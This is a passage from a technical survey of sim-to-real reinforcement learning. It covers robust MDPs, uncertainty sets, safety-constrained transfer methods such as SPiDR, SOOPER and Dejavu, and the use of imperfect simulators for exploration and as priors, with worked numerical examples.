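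$$\mathcal U=\big\{P:\ D\big(P(\cdot\mid s,a),\hat P(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)\le\rho\ \text{ for every } s \text{ and } a\big\}$$

The robust policy is then

$$\pi_{\text{rob}}=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P\in\mathcal U}J_P(\pi),$$

where $J_P(\pi)$ is the return of $\pi$ under model $P$. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, describes this as a game. The engineer picks a policy, and an imaginary opponent called Nature answers with the model in the set that is worst for it.

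Suppose there are only two policies to choose from, with these returns:

| Real system | Bold policy | Cautious policy |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the offline model | 10 | 6 |
| At the edge of the set | 2 | 6 |
| Outside the set (one possible case) | 3 | 0 |

Training on the offline model alone selects the bold policy. Robust training selects the cautious one, because its worst return in the set is 6 and the bold policy's is 2. This raises the guaranteed return by 4, but lowers the return by 4 if the offline model is correct. The choice depends on the set's radius. If the bold policy's return falls linearly from 10 at the offline model to 2 at the edge of the set, the two policies tie when the radius is halved, and robust training selects the bold one at any smaller radius.

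The last row is possible because the guarantee holds only for systems inside the set. Grand-Clément shows that if the engineer builds the set from random data and it contains the real system with probability p, then the real return is at least the guaranteed worst case with probability at least p.

Even inside the set, the promise concerns the return and not the transfer loss. In the table, each policy loses 4 in one of the first two rows. More generally, suppose the set has L1 radius $\rho$, contains the real system and has the right rewards. Any two models in it differ by at most $2\rho$, so the simulation lemma gives

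$$J_{\text{real}}(\pi_{\text{rob}})\ \ge\ \min_{P\in\mathcal U}J_P(\pi_{\text{rob}})\ \ge\ \min_{P\in\mathcal U}J_P(\pi^*)\ \ge\ J_{\text{real}}(\pi^*)-\rho\,\frac{H(H-1)}{2}.$$

This is the same bound on the transfer loss as for a policy trained on the offline model alone.

### Letting Nature choose separately at each state

In the set above, Nature picks the next-state distribution for each state and action independently of its other picks. Researchers call such sets *rectangular*. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) distinguishes *sa-rectangular* sets, where the picks are independent for every state-action pair, from the more general *s-rectangular* sets, where they are independent only between states.

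Independence makes the problem solvable one step at a time, working backwards from the end of the episode:

$$V_h(s)=\max_a\Big[R(s,a)+\min_{p:\,D(p,\hat P(\cdot\mid s,a))\le\rho}\ \sum_{s'}p(s')\,V_{h+1}(s')\Big]$$

With the L1 distance, the inner minimum is easy to compute by moving up to $\rho/2$ of the probability from the best next states to the worst one. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) credits Iyengar and, independently, Nilim and El Ghaoui with showing in 2005 that this kind of calculation works. Without independence between states, the choice of transition probabilities at one state restricts the choices at others. Grand-Clément gives a proof that even computing the worst-case return of one fixed policy can then be NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known or expected.

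Training against the worst plausible model can be too pessimistic when the worst case is chosen separately for each state. Suppose a robot has to cross two stretches of floor that are either both slippery or both rough. The direct route returns 10, minus 3 if the first stretch is slippery and minus 3 if the second is rough, so the robot gets 7 on either floor. But choosing the worst case for each stretch separately makes the first slippery and the second rough, which lowers the return to 4 and makes a detour with a certain return of 6 look better. *Robust Markov Decision Process: Beyond Rectangularity* (2018) proposes a compromise in which all transitions depend on a few uncertain factors that different states share. This is much less conservative, and the best robust policy is still tractable to compute.

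A rectangular set can also make robust training guard against the wrong errors. In the spring task, the simulator omits a 1 percent chance that a firm shove jams the block. An L1 radius of 0.02 is enough to include the real system, but it also allows a 1 percent chance of jamming for gentle shoves. Over 100 steps, the worst-case return is then about 63 for firm shoves and 60 for gentle ones, so robust training chooses firm shoves. In the real system, which is in the set, this policy earns 63, while gentle shoves would earn 95.

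Training against the worst plausible model can also make memory useless. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions, only one of which leads to reward. If the set contains just the two possible models, an agent with memory needs a single try to find out which action is right. If the set also contains every mixture of the two, the worst case can be a model in which each action succeeds half the time, and the agent learns nothing useful by trying them. Grand-Clément proves that for s-rectangular sets that are closed under mixing, some optimal policy needs no memory. Robust training over such sets therefore gives up the benefit of memory, which meta-learning tries to exploit.

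### When the average policy breaks a safety limit

Domain randomization maximises the average return over simulators instead of the minimum. If 90 percent of the simulators match the first row of the table and 10 percent match the second, the bold policy has a much higher average return, at 9.2. It is the better choice if those proportions are right and a return of 2 is acceptable.

*Pessimism Principle Can Be Effective* (2025) compared robust transfer with non-robust baselines, including domain randomization, at five levels of uncertainty about the target, each defined by the radius of an uncertainty set. The robust methods did 16 to 151 percent better, but the test suited them because they train against such sets.

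Averages are riskier when the policy must keep a cost within a limit. An example by As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, shows that randomization can fail even if every simulator is very close to reality. From the starting state, two actions each lead to one of two states that the agent can never leave. One of these gives a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 at every step, and the other gives neither. With a discount factor of 0.99, a simulation error of 0.05 and a cost limit of 54.45, the numbers are:

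| Action | Chance of the costly state, simulated | Chance, real | Expected cost, simulated | Expected cost, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.55 | 0.60 | 54.45 | 59.40 |
| Second | 0.50 | 0.55 | 49.50 | 54.45 |

The first action earns more reward and just meets the limit in simulation, so training selects it. On the real system it breaks the limit, and only the second action is safe. The same construction works for any error up to 0.25. All the simulators in the example are identical and underestimate the cost, so averaging over them isn't really what causes the violation.

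The remedy is to add the possible model error to the cost during training. If $L_C$ is the Lipschitz constant of the expected future cost, the simulation argument shows that a policy is safe on the real system if it meets the limit with the cost

$$\tilde c(s,a)=c(s,a)+\gamma L_C\,\max_{\xi}W_1\big(P_\xi,P_{\text{real}}\big)(s,a),$$

where $\xi$ runs over the simulators. In the example, $L_C$ is 100 and the Wasserstein distance is 0.05, so both actions get a penalty of 4.95. The second action then lands exactly on the limit and the first exceeds it. (The penalty as printed in the paper has an extra factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is also safe but a hundred times larger than necessary here.)

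Nobody can compute this penalty without knowing the real system. SPiDR replaces it with $\lambda\,v(s,a)$, where $v$ measures how much the next states vary when several randomly drawn simulators take the same action from the same state. The safety proof still holds only if $\lambda v$ is at least as large as the exact penalty. As and colleagues show that the real error is at most a multiple of $v$ plus some further terms, one of which covers mismatch that the simulators share. In their own example, all the mismatch is shared, so the simulators all make the same predictions and $v$ measures only the randomness of the outcome, which is slightly *larger* for the safe action. In the spring task, if no simulator includes the jam and there is no other noise, $v$ is zero and a firm shove gets no penalty.

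### SPiDR's results

Six simulated tasks had test environments that differed from the training environments, for instance in a mass that had not varied during training. SPiDR kept the cost within its limit in all six, whereas ordinary domain randomization and training in a single simulator exceeded the limit in all six.

The hardest case was a race car whose training simulator left out the tyre forces and detailed motor behaviour included in the test version. SPiDR was the only method that stayed within the limit, and it also beat RAMU, an earlier robust method. Widening the throttle parameter's range from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9 did not make ordinary randomization safe. In Han and Feng's navigation test, however, SPiDR went slightly over the limit.

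On hardware, As and colleagues ran five trials per policy on a small remote-controlled race car and ten on a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. For the Go1, the limit applied to the number of steps on which any joint came close to the end of its range. SPiDR stayed within the limit on both machines, while domain randomization met it in simulation but far exceeded it on hardware. SPiDR's caution had little effect on reward. The Go1's reward fell by a similar amount with both methods, and on the car SPiDR earned more, because the faster policies from domain randomization often overshot the target. SPiDR completed every Go1 trial without a fall, while RAMU followed its commands in only 12 percent of trials. RAMU had trained in a single simulator, so part of that difference probably comes from randomization.

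The main weakness is the choice of $\lambda$, which As and colleagues set to a large value at first and then lower on the real system until the measured cost is close to the limit. The first deployment can be safe without any real data if the starting value is large enough, but the method's good performance depends on tuning $\lambda$ in hardware trials.

They also tried lowering the cost limit in simulation, which would be easier. This reduced the cost on the real car, but not by enough, even with a simulated limit of zero, which the training algorithm couldn't meet.

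### A learned model that works against the policy

If the offline model is a neural network, an engineer can search the uncertainty set by training the network itself. *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called ROMBRL. The method first fits a model to logged data. It then trains the policy to raise its return in the model and the model to lower that return, while keeping the model's average Kullback-Leibler divergence from the original fit below a radius. Because the limit applies to the average over all recorded states and actions, the uncertainty set is not rectangular, and the model can move far from the original fit in a few states if it stays close in the rest.

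An earlier method, RAMBO, alternates between updating the policy and updating the model, treating each as fixed while it updates the other. ROMBRL's policy updates account for how the model will respond. In a test on one data set, this change alone improved the return only slightly over alternating updates. The return rose substantially when the policy updates also accounted for how the algorithm enforces the radius.

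Chen, Xu and colleagues tested ROMBRL on simulated robots from the D4RL benchmark and added random noise to every movement, with a standard deviation of 5 percent of the change in state. These are average scores over nine data sets, where 100 is roughly expert level:

| Method | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| ROMBRL | 92.8 | 93.4 |
| MOBILE | 95.9 | 85.3 |
| RORL | 89.5 | 78.7 |
| CQL | 80.4 | 77.5 |
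| COMBO | 89.3 | 72.2 |
| EDAC | 93.0 | 68.3 |
| RAMBO | 82.7 | 66.0 |

ROMBRL scored about 3 points lower than MOBILE, the best method without noise, in the clean test and 8 points higher in the noisy one. Over all twelve noisy data sets, ROMBRL averaged 77.7 to MOBILE's 70.7 and ranked first on seven.

It is less clear that worst-case training is the reason. RAMBO also trains against an adversarial model, yet it lost a fifth of its score, while CQL, which uses no model, lost under 4 percent. The noise also averages to zero, which makes it a gentler test than a consistent error, such as a push that is always too short.

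A second test used three control tasks for a tokamak, a type of fusion reactor, simulated by networks trained on data from a real one. ROMBRL's average tracking error was 47.1, compared with 68.3 for CQL, the next best, and 167.6 for RAMBO. EDAC did better than ROMBRL on one of the three tasks.

### Testing a policy before deployment

Worst-case training with neural networks only approximates the worst case, so an engineer may want to check the finished policy. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, alternate between training and checking:

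1. Start with a region of starting states in which a simple linear controller is provably stable, assuming a linear model of the system.
2. Train a neural network on a sample of scenarios from this region, with most effort on those it handles worst. A scenario is a starting state plus a sequence of disturbances.
3. Draw new scenarios in the simulator. If the policy breaks a safety limit or its return is too low, add the failed scenarios to the sample and train again.
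4. If the policy passes, enlarge the region in one direction and repeat, until it can't grow any further.

If a policy gets through 459 independent scenarios without a failure, the check gives 99 percent confidence that it fails in at most 1 percent of scenarios. A policy with a higher failure rate would have less than a 1 percent chance of passing, since $0.99^{459}<0.01$. This confidence applies only to a single test, because repeated retraining and retesting gives bad policies several chances to pass.

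On a cart-pole, where a cart has to balance a pole, the final region was 6.14 times as large as the linear controller's, and on a quadrotor drone it was 224 times as large. If these figures are ratios of volume, both regions grew by about 57 percent per dimension, because the drone's state has twelve dimensions and the cart-pole's has four.

Four policies trained with standard reinforcement learning and domain randomization all failed the check. In the enlarged regions, they broke a safety limit in 7 to 20 percent of cart-pole scenarios and 15 to 54 percent of drone scenarios, although their training had converged. The comparison is far from equal, because these policies were trained on one processor core, while the verified policies used up to 1,000 cores for a broadly similar number of hours.

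On hardware, Curcio and colleagues compared two verified policies with the linear controller, both with and without a powerful fan blowing at the machine. The policy trained with sensor and motor noise did best overall. With the cart 28 cm from its target and no fan, it settled in 1.7 seconds, while the linear controller took 19. On the drone, the linear controller failed when the fan was on. The policies that had failed verification never ran on hardware, so the experiment can't show whether passing verification predicts safe transfer.

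The certificate covers only the scenarios in the simulator. Policies from the first round of training had passed the same check for the smaller region, but one then failed to balance the pole, and both drone policies failed to complete a course in a more detailed simulator. Curcio and colleagues conclude that the size of the verified region indicates whether a policy is ready to deploy. The failures are also a reason to be cautious about the certificate itself, although the tests may have taken the policies outside the region it covered.

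### Where the radius comes from

*Learning When to Stop* objects that robust methods require the engineer to choose an uncertainty set in advance, which assumes the engineer knows how reality will differ from the model. In practice, the set's radius is often a guess. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes raising the radius by hand until performance in the unchanged environment collapses, then adjusting another setting to compensate. Chen, Xu and colleagues found that ROMBRL's radius should match the size of the disturbance, which an engineer usually doesn't know beforehand.

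Robust training can still help when the radius, the assumed limit on model mismatch, is smaller than the real shift. *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty* (2026) measures the outcome of medical treatment policies in months. The best training radius grew with the size of the shift. But when the shift was 1, twice the largest radius used in training, a robust policy reached 25.1 months, compared with 17.5 for ordinary reinforcement learning.

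The size of the uncertainty set can instead be based on the available models. *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces* (2026) uses mixtures of several base models as the uncertainty set, so the set is large where the models differ and small where they agree. This avoids having to choose a radius but again relies on the convex-hull assumption.

Another reply is to move the centre of the set. A set centred on a distant source model must be very wide to include the real system, which makes the policy too pessimistic, so *Robust Transfer Learning with Side Information* (2026) centres the set on an estimate of the real dynamics. For example, a set centred on the simulator's 1 cm push needs a radius of 1 cm to include the real 2 cm push, so it also includes a block that doesn't move. If a few measurements put the push at 1.9 cm, a set centred there needs a radius of only 0.1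 cm.

Data can also give each action its own radius. Suppose the engineer in the spring task records 300 firm and 300 gentle shoves and sees three jams, all after firm ones. The 95 percent upper limits on the chance of a jam are about 2.6 percent for firm shoves and 1 percent for gentle ones. With these limits, the worst-case returns are about 36 for firm shoves and 60 for gentle ones, so robust training now picks gentle shoves, whose true return is 95.

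Such estimates can be turned into guarantees, under assumptions about what is uncertain. *Data-driven robust Markov decision processes on Borel spaces* (2026) proves finite-sample guarantees when only the distribution of the random disturbances is unknown. Chen, Xu and colleagues derive a radius within which the true model lies with high probability, provided that it belongs to the class they fit. For continuous states, this radius is roughly proportional to the number of distinct recorded state-action pairs divided by the number of recorded transitions. On a real robot almost every pair is distinct, so the ratio stays near 1 and more data barely shrinks the radius.

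*Conformal prediction* needs no assumption about the form of the errors. The engineer sets some recordings aside, measures the model's error on each, and picks a radius that covers most of these errors. With 99 recordings, a radius equal to the 95th smallest error covers the next error with at least 95 percent probability. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) sets a Kullback-Leibler radius this way, for a model that predicts an internal summary of the sensor readings. The guarantee holds only if new errors come from the same source as the recorded ones. A robust policy visits different states from the policy that made the recordings, so the engineer would have to run the robust policy on the real system to check whether the radius still holds.

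## Learning on the real system with a wrong simulator

Robust training prepares a policy for errors the simulator might have, but the policy stays just as cautious after real data shows which errors are present. An engineer can find those errors by running some episodes on the real system. With several simulators, the engineer can learn how to weight them, as in the algorithm of Modi and colleagues, but the error of the best mixture remains. A wrong simulator can still reduce the number of real episodes needed, by an amount that depends on where it is wrong and what the engineer uses it for.

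### Counting the wrong state-action pairs

Jiang (2018), in *PAC Reinforcement Learning with an Imperfect Model*, measures the model gap by counting wrong state-action pairs. A pair is wrong if its simulated and real next-state distributions differ by more than a small total variation $\xi$. Jiang proves that even one wrong pair can make a simulator useless if the agent doesn't know which pair it is.

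The proof uses a problem that is hard for the same reason as the maze in which one end point gives a reward slightly more often than the rest. The agent chooses once among $A$ actions, one of which has an expected reward $\varepsilon$ higher than the others. In the simulator, all the actions have the same expected reward, so it is wrong about only one of them, but finding the better action still takes on the order of $A/\varepsilon^2$ real episodes, as many as without a simulator.

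Jiang illustrates the problem with a grid world where the reward lies behind a long wall with one gate. If the simulated wall has no gate, every policy has a simulated return of 0, and the agent has no reason to try one part of the wall before another. If the simulator puts the gate in the wrong place, the agent goes there, hits the wall, and corrects the simulator, which then has no gate and leaves the agent with the same problem.

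To fix this, Jiang requires the simulator to be *always optimistic*, meaning that no matter which of the wrong pairs the engineer corrects, the best return in the corrected simulator is at least the best real return. The spring simulator that omits the jams meets this condition, because each correction only adds jams that the real system also has. The broken simulator in which the block never moves fails it. That simulator predicts a return of 0 for "never push", which matches the real return, so the agent has no reason to explore further.

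Jiang's first algorithm repairs the simulator as it goes, for returns between 0 and 1:

1. Compute the best policy in the current simulator and run it on the real system.
2. If the real return is at most $0.7\varepsilon$ below the simulated one, stop and keep the policy.
3. Otherwise, keep running the policy and record the next state after every pair it visits.
4. Once some pair has enough records, replace the simulated probabilities there with the recorded frequencies, and start again.

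If the real return falls short in the second step, the policy must be visiting wrong pairs that the algorithm has not yet repaired, at least $\varepsilon/10$ times per episode on average. The episodes that follow are therefore bound to produce useful records. For $k$ wrong pairs, the algorithm needs at most about

$$\frac{k^2H^4}{\varepsilon^3}$$

real episodes, up to logarithmic factors, however many states there are. One factor of $k$ is the number of repairs. The other arises because each repair has to be accurate enough for up to $2^k$ partly repaired simulators, and the number of records this takes grows with the logarithm of $2^k$. If the simulator is not always optimistic, the algorithm still comes within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest best return among the partly repaired simulators.

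Many simulators don't let the engineer edit individual transitions, so Jiang's second algorithm leaves the simulator unchanged. It ends the simulated episode whenever the policy reaches a state-action pair where real data has shown the simulator to be wrong. This lowers $H^4$ to $H^2$ in the bound, but it can rule out good routes. Suppose the simulator has the gate in the right place but wrongly teleports the agent from the gate to the reward. The repair algorithm would learn where the gate really leads, whereas the second algorithm would treat it as a dead end.

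Both algorithms alternate between simulation and real trials. Jiang proves that this is necessary, because no algorithm can achieve a comparable bound if the choice of real data doesn't depend on the simulator, even when the simulator is always optimistic.

The amount of real-system data needed thus grows with the square of the number of wrong pairs, regardless of how wrong each one is. This approach suits isolated faults such as a missing obstacle. But a wrong friction value changes almost every transition, and the repair algorithm tolerates very little error ($\xi$ is 4 in a million for $H=50$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$). Jiang calls the assumption that few pairs are wrong a major limitation.

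### Transferring exploration instead of the solution

Wagenmaker and colleagues study a simulator that may be wrong everywhere, by at most $\varepsilon_{\text{sim}}$ in total variation. The simulation lemma then bounds the transfer loss of the policy that performs best in the simulator by $2H^2\varepsilon_{\text{sim}}$. To do better, the agent has to learn from real data, but a policy trained to solve the task may not collect the data the agent needs.

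The example works like a combination lock. The agent has two actions, and it reaches a certain state near the end of the episode only if it has chosen action 1 at every step. The simulator is wrong only about what happens after that state. This error makes action 2 look best from the start in simulation, although action 1 is best in reality. The task-solving policy always chooses action 2, so it never reaches the state that would reveal the error. Random actions hardly help, because an agent that acts entirely at random reaches that state in only about one in half a million 20-step episodes.

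A policy trained in the simulator to reach that state would also reach it in reality, because the two environments agree up to that point. Wagenmaker and colleagues therefore transfer a set of *exploratory policies* that together visit as much of the simulator as possible. Bumping into a puck in various ways to see how it moves requires much less precision than solving a task can.

Large environments have too many states to visit each one. Wagenmaker and colleagues avoid this by assuming that both environments are *low-rank*, meaning that $d$ features of the state and action determine the transition probabilities:

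$$P_h(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\phi_i(s,a)\,\mu_{h,i}(s')$$

The exploratory policies then only need to cover the $d$ features. Coverage is the smallest eigenvalue of the average of $\phi\phi^\top$ over the visited pairs, and it is close to zero if some combination of features hardly ever occurs. Let $\lambda$ be the best coverage any policy achieves in the simulator at the step where coverage is hardest. The real system's features may differ from the simulator's, and the agent doesn't know the real ones.

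For each step $h$, the algorithm trains policies that cover the simulated features at that step. On the real system, it runs one of these policies up to step $h$ and then acts at random until the episode ends. It fits a value function to the data by least squares. It then compares the resulting policy with the policy trained in the simulator to solve the task, using further real episodes, and keeps the better one.

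The random actions are necessary because two environments can be close in total variation and still have different features, so policies that cover the simulated features may miss some of the real ones. Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that the exploratory policies get within a few steps of the relevant real states, and that this number of steps grows only logarithmically. This makes acting at random practical for the remaining steps, although it would be hopeless over a whole episode.

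### How accurate the simulator has to be

With $A$ actions, the theorem requires

$$\varepsilon_{\text{sim}}\le\frac{\lambda}{64\,d\,H\,A^3},$$

and the algorithm then finds a policy with a transfer loss of at most $\varepsilon$ in about $d^2H^{16}/\varepsilon^8$ real episodes, up to a constant and logarithms. The simulator's error matters only as a threshold. Below it, the number of episodes doesn't depend on $\varepsilon_{\text{sim}}$, and $\varepsilon$ can be as small as the engineer likes. Above it, the theorem guarantees nothing. On the combination lock, direct transfer with random actions needs a number of episodes that grows exponentially with the horizon.

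The theorem has little practical use because its threshold is so strict. Coverage $\lambda$ can't exceed $1/d$, so with two features and two actions, $\varepsilon_{\text{sim}}$ must be below $1/(2048H)$. The simulation lemma then limits the loss from direct transfer to $H/1024$, or 0.1 percent of the largest possible return, and the limit is lower with more features or actions. The exponential saving therefore applies only to the episodes needed to recover this small loss.

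The experiments are more encouraging because they used simulators too inaccurate for direct transfer to work. Wagenmaker and colleagues trained a group of policies together with a network that predicts which policy produced a given state. Each policy earned the task reward plus a bonus for being easy to identify, which encouraged the policies to behave differently from one another. The policies then collected data on the target system for soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that can learn from other policies' data.

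In one simulated test, a robot had to touch a hanging ball with the tip of a chopstick, and the target simulator had different action limits and a different control rate from the training simulator. Data from the task-solving policy never included a reward, so SAC learned nothing from it. The exploratory policies sometimes touched the ball, which was enough for SAC to learn the task. In a simulated hammering task, where the nail's position and stiffness were far outside the training range, both approaches learned, but the exploratory one learned faster and ended with a much higher success rate.

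In the hardware test, a Franka arm had to push a 75 mm puck from the centre of a surface to its edge. The researchers trained 15 exploratory policies for 20 million steps in a simulator that randomized the table's friction. Fine-tuning the task-solving policy on the real arm with SAC settled on a poor solution in all six runs. When SAC used data from the exploratory policies instead, it succeeded in all six. If the two approaches were equally good, a split this lopsided would occur in about one in 460 experiments. Six runs on one task can't show how often exploration helps in general, but they show that a simulator can be useful even when the policy that solves the task in simulation fails on the real arm.

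### Accurate only where one policy goes

Real data can also help the engineer choose between wrong simulators, without any attempt to repair them. Dong and colleagues start from an exact version of the simulation lemma. For a policy $\pi$ with real value function $V$,

$$J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)-J_{\text{real}}(\pi)=\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P_{\text{sim}}}[V(s')]-\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P_{\text{real}}}[V(s')]\Big],$$

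where the outer average runs over the pairs that $\pi$ visits in the simulator. Errors at all other pairs drop out, which is why the short-track simulator is exact for the policy that stops at 6 cm. The sticky simulator predicts a return of about 6.7 for that policy instead of 7.

The engineer has recordings of some other behaviour and doesn't know $V$. Dong and colleagues therefore weight each recorded pair by how much more often $\pi$ visits it in the simulator than it occurs in the recordings, then take the largest prediction error over a class of candidate value functions. Where the weight would exceed a cutoff $\zeta$, the recordings contain too little data, so they assume the worst possible error. Subtracting these errors from the simulated return gives a cautious estimate of the real return, and the engineer picks the policy with the highest estimate under any of the models.

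The estimate needs no new real episodes. Its statistical error scales as $\sqrt{\zeta/n}$ for $n$ recorded transitions, so a higher cutoff $\zeta$ covers more behaviour but needs more data. More data does not reduce the error from misspecification, which grows in proportion to the model's error along the policy's path. The method selected better policies than an earlier method, MML, on a simple linear task and was competitive on the D4RL benchmark. But it can only choose among the policies and models it has, so it won't find a good policy whose path every model gets wrong.

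### The simulator as a first guess

Learning a new model from real data can correct errors that are present everywhere, but a neural network that starts from nothing needs a lot of data. Rothfuss and colleagues and Treven and colleagues use the simulator as a *prior*, a first guess that the data can override. Their methods are called SIM-FSVGD and SIMPEL. Both describe the real next state as

$$h(x)=g(x,\varphi)+\tilde h(x),$$

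where $x$ is the state and action, $g$ is the simulator with randomly drawn parameters $\varphi$, and $\tilde h$ is a random smooth function drawn from a Gaussian process. The engineer sets how large this correction tends to be and how quickly it varies. For the block, $\varphi$ could be the push distance, and $\tilde h$ would let that distance change along the track.

The methods then train a group of neural networks. Each update moves the networks' predictions towards the recorded data where there is any, and towards typical draws of $h$ elsewhere. It also pushes the predictions apart, so their spread indicates how uncertain the model is. A common alternative first fits the simulator's parameters and then trains a network on the remaining error. In a one-dimensional test with two data points, this alternative also got the average prediction right, but it greatly overstated the uncertainty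 away from the data.

The hardware task was drift parking with the remote-controlled car whose simulator leaves out tyre forces. The car had to turn through 180 degrees and park about 2 m away. With the simulator as a prior, the car came close to the target in its first episode and parked almost perfectly by the tenth. Ten episodes amount to about 33 seconds of driving, at 100 steps per episode and 30 steps a second. Without the prior, the car didn't move in the first episode and drove away from the target in the tenth. Overall, the prior roughly halved the number of episodes needed.

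Treven and colleagues also trained policies from recordings of the car being driven manually. SIMPEL did best on the real car. A version with a more detailed simulator as its prior matched a network trained without a simulator on five times as much data.

Both papers criticise meta-learning for assuming that the real task comes from the same distribution as the training tasks, and for usually needing a great deal of data and computation before deployment. The first criticism is a fair objection to the theory, since a set of simulators without tyre forces contains nothing like the real car. But the car experiments don't show that meta-learning would have failed there, because they didn't test a meta-learned policy. They compared the new methods with fitted simulators and with networks trained without a simulator. The six-legged robot that adapted to a missing leg shows that meta-learning can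 work outside its training conditions.

The Gaussian process assumes smooth errors in the average next state, so it could not represent a 1 percent chance of a jam. Neither paper gives a formula for how the amount of real data needed grows with the simulator's error. In the tests, the prior helped most when data was scarce. With plenty of data, the methods did about as well as ordinary networks, which suggests that a poor simulator does little harm in the long run.

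### Measuring first or randomizing widely

If the simulator's only fault is a few wrong parameter values, a flexible correction may be unnecessary. In *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, Rizvi and Tomar (2026) compare system identification with domain randomization on a simulated pendulum. A second simulator with a hidden mass of 2.0 and rod length of 1.5 stood in for the real system, while the initial guess was 1.0 for both. They varied the number of real runs used for measurement and the width of the randomization around the estimate, and trained ten policies for each combination. Returns are negative, and higher is better:

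| Real runs | Randomization | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | −771 |
| 0 | Up to 50 percent around the initial guess | −764 |
| 0 | Full plausible range, including the true values | −749 |
| 5 | None | about −420 |
| 10 | None | −344 |
| 50 | None | −337 |

Ten runs closed almost the whole gap. Once there was any real data, randomizing around the estimate lowered the return, by 18 to 35 points at a width of 20 percent and by 165 to 198 points at a width of 50 percent. The parameter estimates didn't have to be accurate to close the gap. After 50 runs, their average distance from the true values was still 0.64, down from 1.12 for the initial guess.

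Randomization takes place in simulation and uses no real runs, so the experiment tests whether it adds anything to measurement, not how to divide a budget, as the title suggests. Here it added nothing. Rizvi and Tomar say the full range did poorly because one policy for all pendulums is mediocre on each. That problem applies to policies without memory, which standard SAC produces. A policy with memory might have identified the pendulum from its first few swings, but they didn't test one.

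Measurement added 29 points when the initial guess was close and about 400 when it was far off. The number of runs needed depended mostly on sensor noise. About five runs were enough with half the noise, while nearly 50 were needed with twice the noise. A worse guess doesn't necessarily require more measurement, because the fit searches the whole plausible range regardless of the initial guess.

These results hold only because some setting of the simulator's parameters matches the true pendulum. Rizvi and Tomar stress this limit and expect randomization to be more useful when the simulator lacks a mechanism that the real system has, as the car's simulator does. An engineer can reasonably measure the real system first and then check whether the fitted simulator still makes systematic errors.

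### Learning with a safe policy in reserve

Exploration on a real system can break it. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, start from a cautious policy that an engineer has trained in simulation or on recordings. Their algorithm, SOOPER, uses it as a backup while learning a better one. The expected total cost, such as damage, has to stay below a limit $\ell$. Before each action $a_t$, SOOPER checks whether

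$$\sum_{i<t}\gamma^i c_i+\gamma^t\,Q(s_t,a_t)<\ell.$$

The sum is the cost so far. $Q$ is a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the action and then following the backup policy, with a penalty wherever the learned model is uncertain. If the condition fails, the backup policy takes over.

The new policy trains in a model learned from the real data. A simulated episode ends whenever the backup would take over, and the policy then receives a low estimate of the reward the backup would still collect. It therefore learns to avoid a takeover only when doing so would bring more reward. A bonus for visiting uncertain states encourages it to collect data that will later relax the safety check.

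Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every episode stays within the limit on expected cost. They also bound the total reward lost during learning. For sufficiently simple dynamics, the average loss per episode goes to zero. The proofs assume smooth dynamics with Gaussian noise and a model whose uncertainty estimates cover its actual error. The backup policy must also be safe for every system within a known distance $u(s,a)$ of the simulator.

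The guarantee applies only if $u$ is large enough to cover the simulator's error. But with a larger $u$, the backup policy must be more cautious and take over earlier, so the agent starts with less reward and less freedom to explore. If $u$ is too large, there may be no policy that is safe for every system it allows. In practice, SOOPER measures uncertainty by how much neural networks disagree, which, like SPiDR's penalty, can miss a shared error.

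In five simulated tasks with altered dynamics, SOOPER stayed within the cost limit throughout learning and matched or beat every other method that did so. On hardware, SOOPER learned to drive a small race car to a goal behind three tyres, starting from a policy trained in a physics simulator. Over five runs, it roughly doubled that policy's reward and always kept the measured cost within the limit.

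### Testing a new policy before it runs

SOOPER needs a limit on the simulator's error. Dejavu, the method in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, does not. A safe *baseline policy* $\pi$ is already running on the real system, and the engineer trains a candidate $\tilde\pi$ in simulation to replace it. Dejavu decides whether to deploy the candidate using only real runs of the baseline. It reweights the cost $c_t$ of each step by how much more likely the candidate was to choose the same actions:

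$$X=\sum_{t<H}\gamma^t\,\min\!\Big(\prod_{i\le t}\frac{\tilde\pi(a_i\mid s_i)}{\pi(a_i\mid s_i)},\ \rho_{\max}\Big)\,c_t$$

The real transition probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel, and the simulator does not appear in the formula. If no weight exceeds the cap $\rho_{\max}$, the average of $X$ is the candidate's expected real cost over $H$ steps. Dejavu adds an allowance for later costs.

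The test works like a series of bets. A gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets after each run that the candidate's cost is below the limit. If the candidate is unsafe, the odds are fair or worse, and the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. Dejavu deploys the candidate once the money reaches $1/\alpha$. The engineer can check after every few runs without weakening the guarantee.

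Repeated tests would eventually let an unsafe policy through, so Dejavu divides a fixed total risk among all future tests. The basic shares, $\alpha/2$, $\alpha/6$, $\alpha/12$ and so on, add up to $\alpha$. When a candidate passes, its share goes to later tests. In the experiments, the chance of ever deploying an unsafe policy was at most 10 percent, including a 2.5 percent chance that the first baseline was unsafe.

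A bad simulator can't break this guarantee, but it increases the number of real runs the test needs. Let $s$ be the *slack*, the limit minus both the candidate's real cost and the allowance for later costs. The number of runs needed grows like $1/s^2$ when $X$ varies a lot, and like $1/s$ otherwise. Suppose the limit is 10, the engineer trains the candidate to stay below 6 in simulation, and later costs are negligible. If the simulator underestimates the cost by 2, the slack is at least 2. If it underestimates by 3, the slack may be only 1, and the test may need four times as many runs. If it underestimates by 4 or more, the candidate may never pass.

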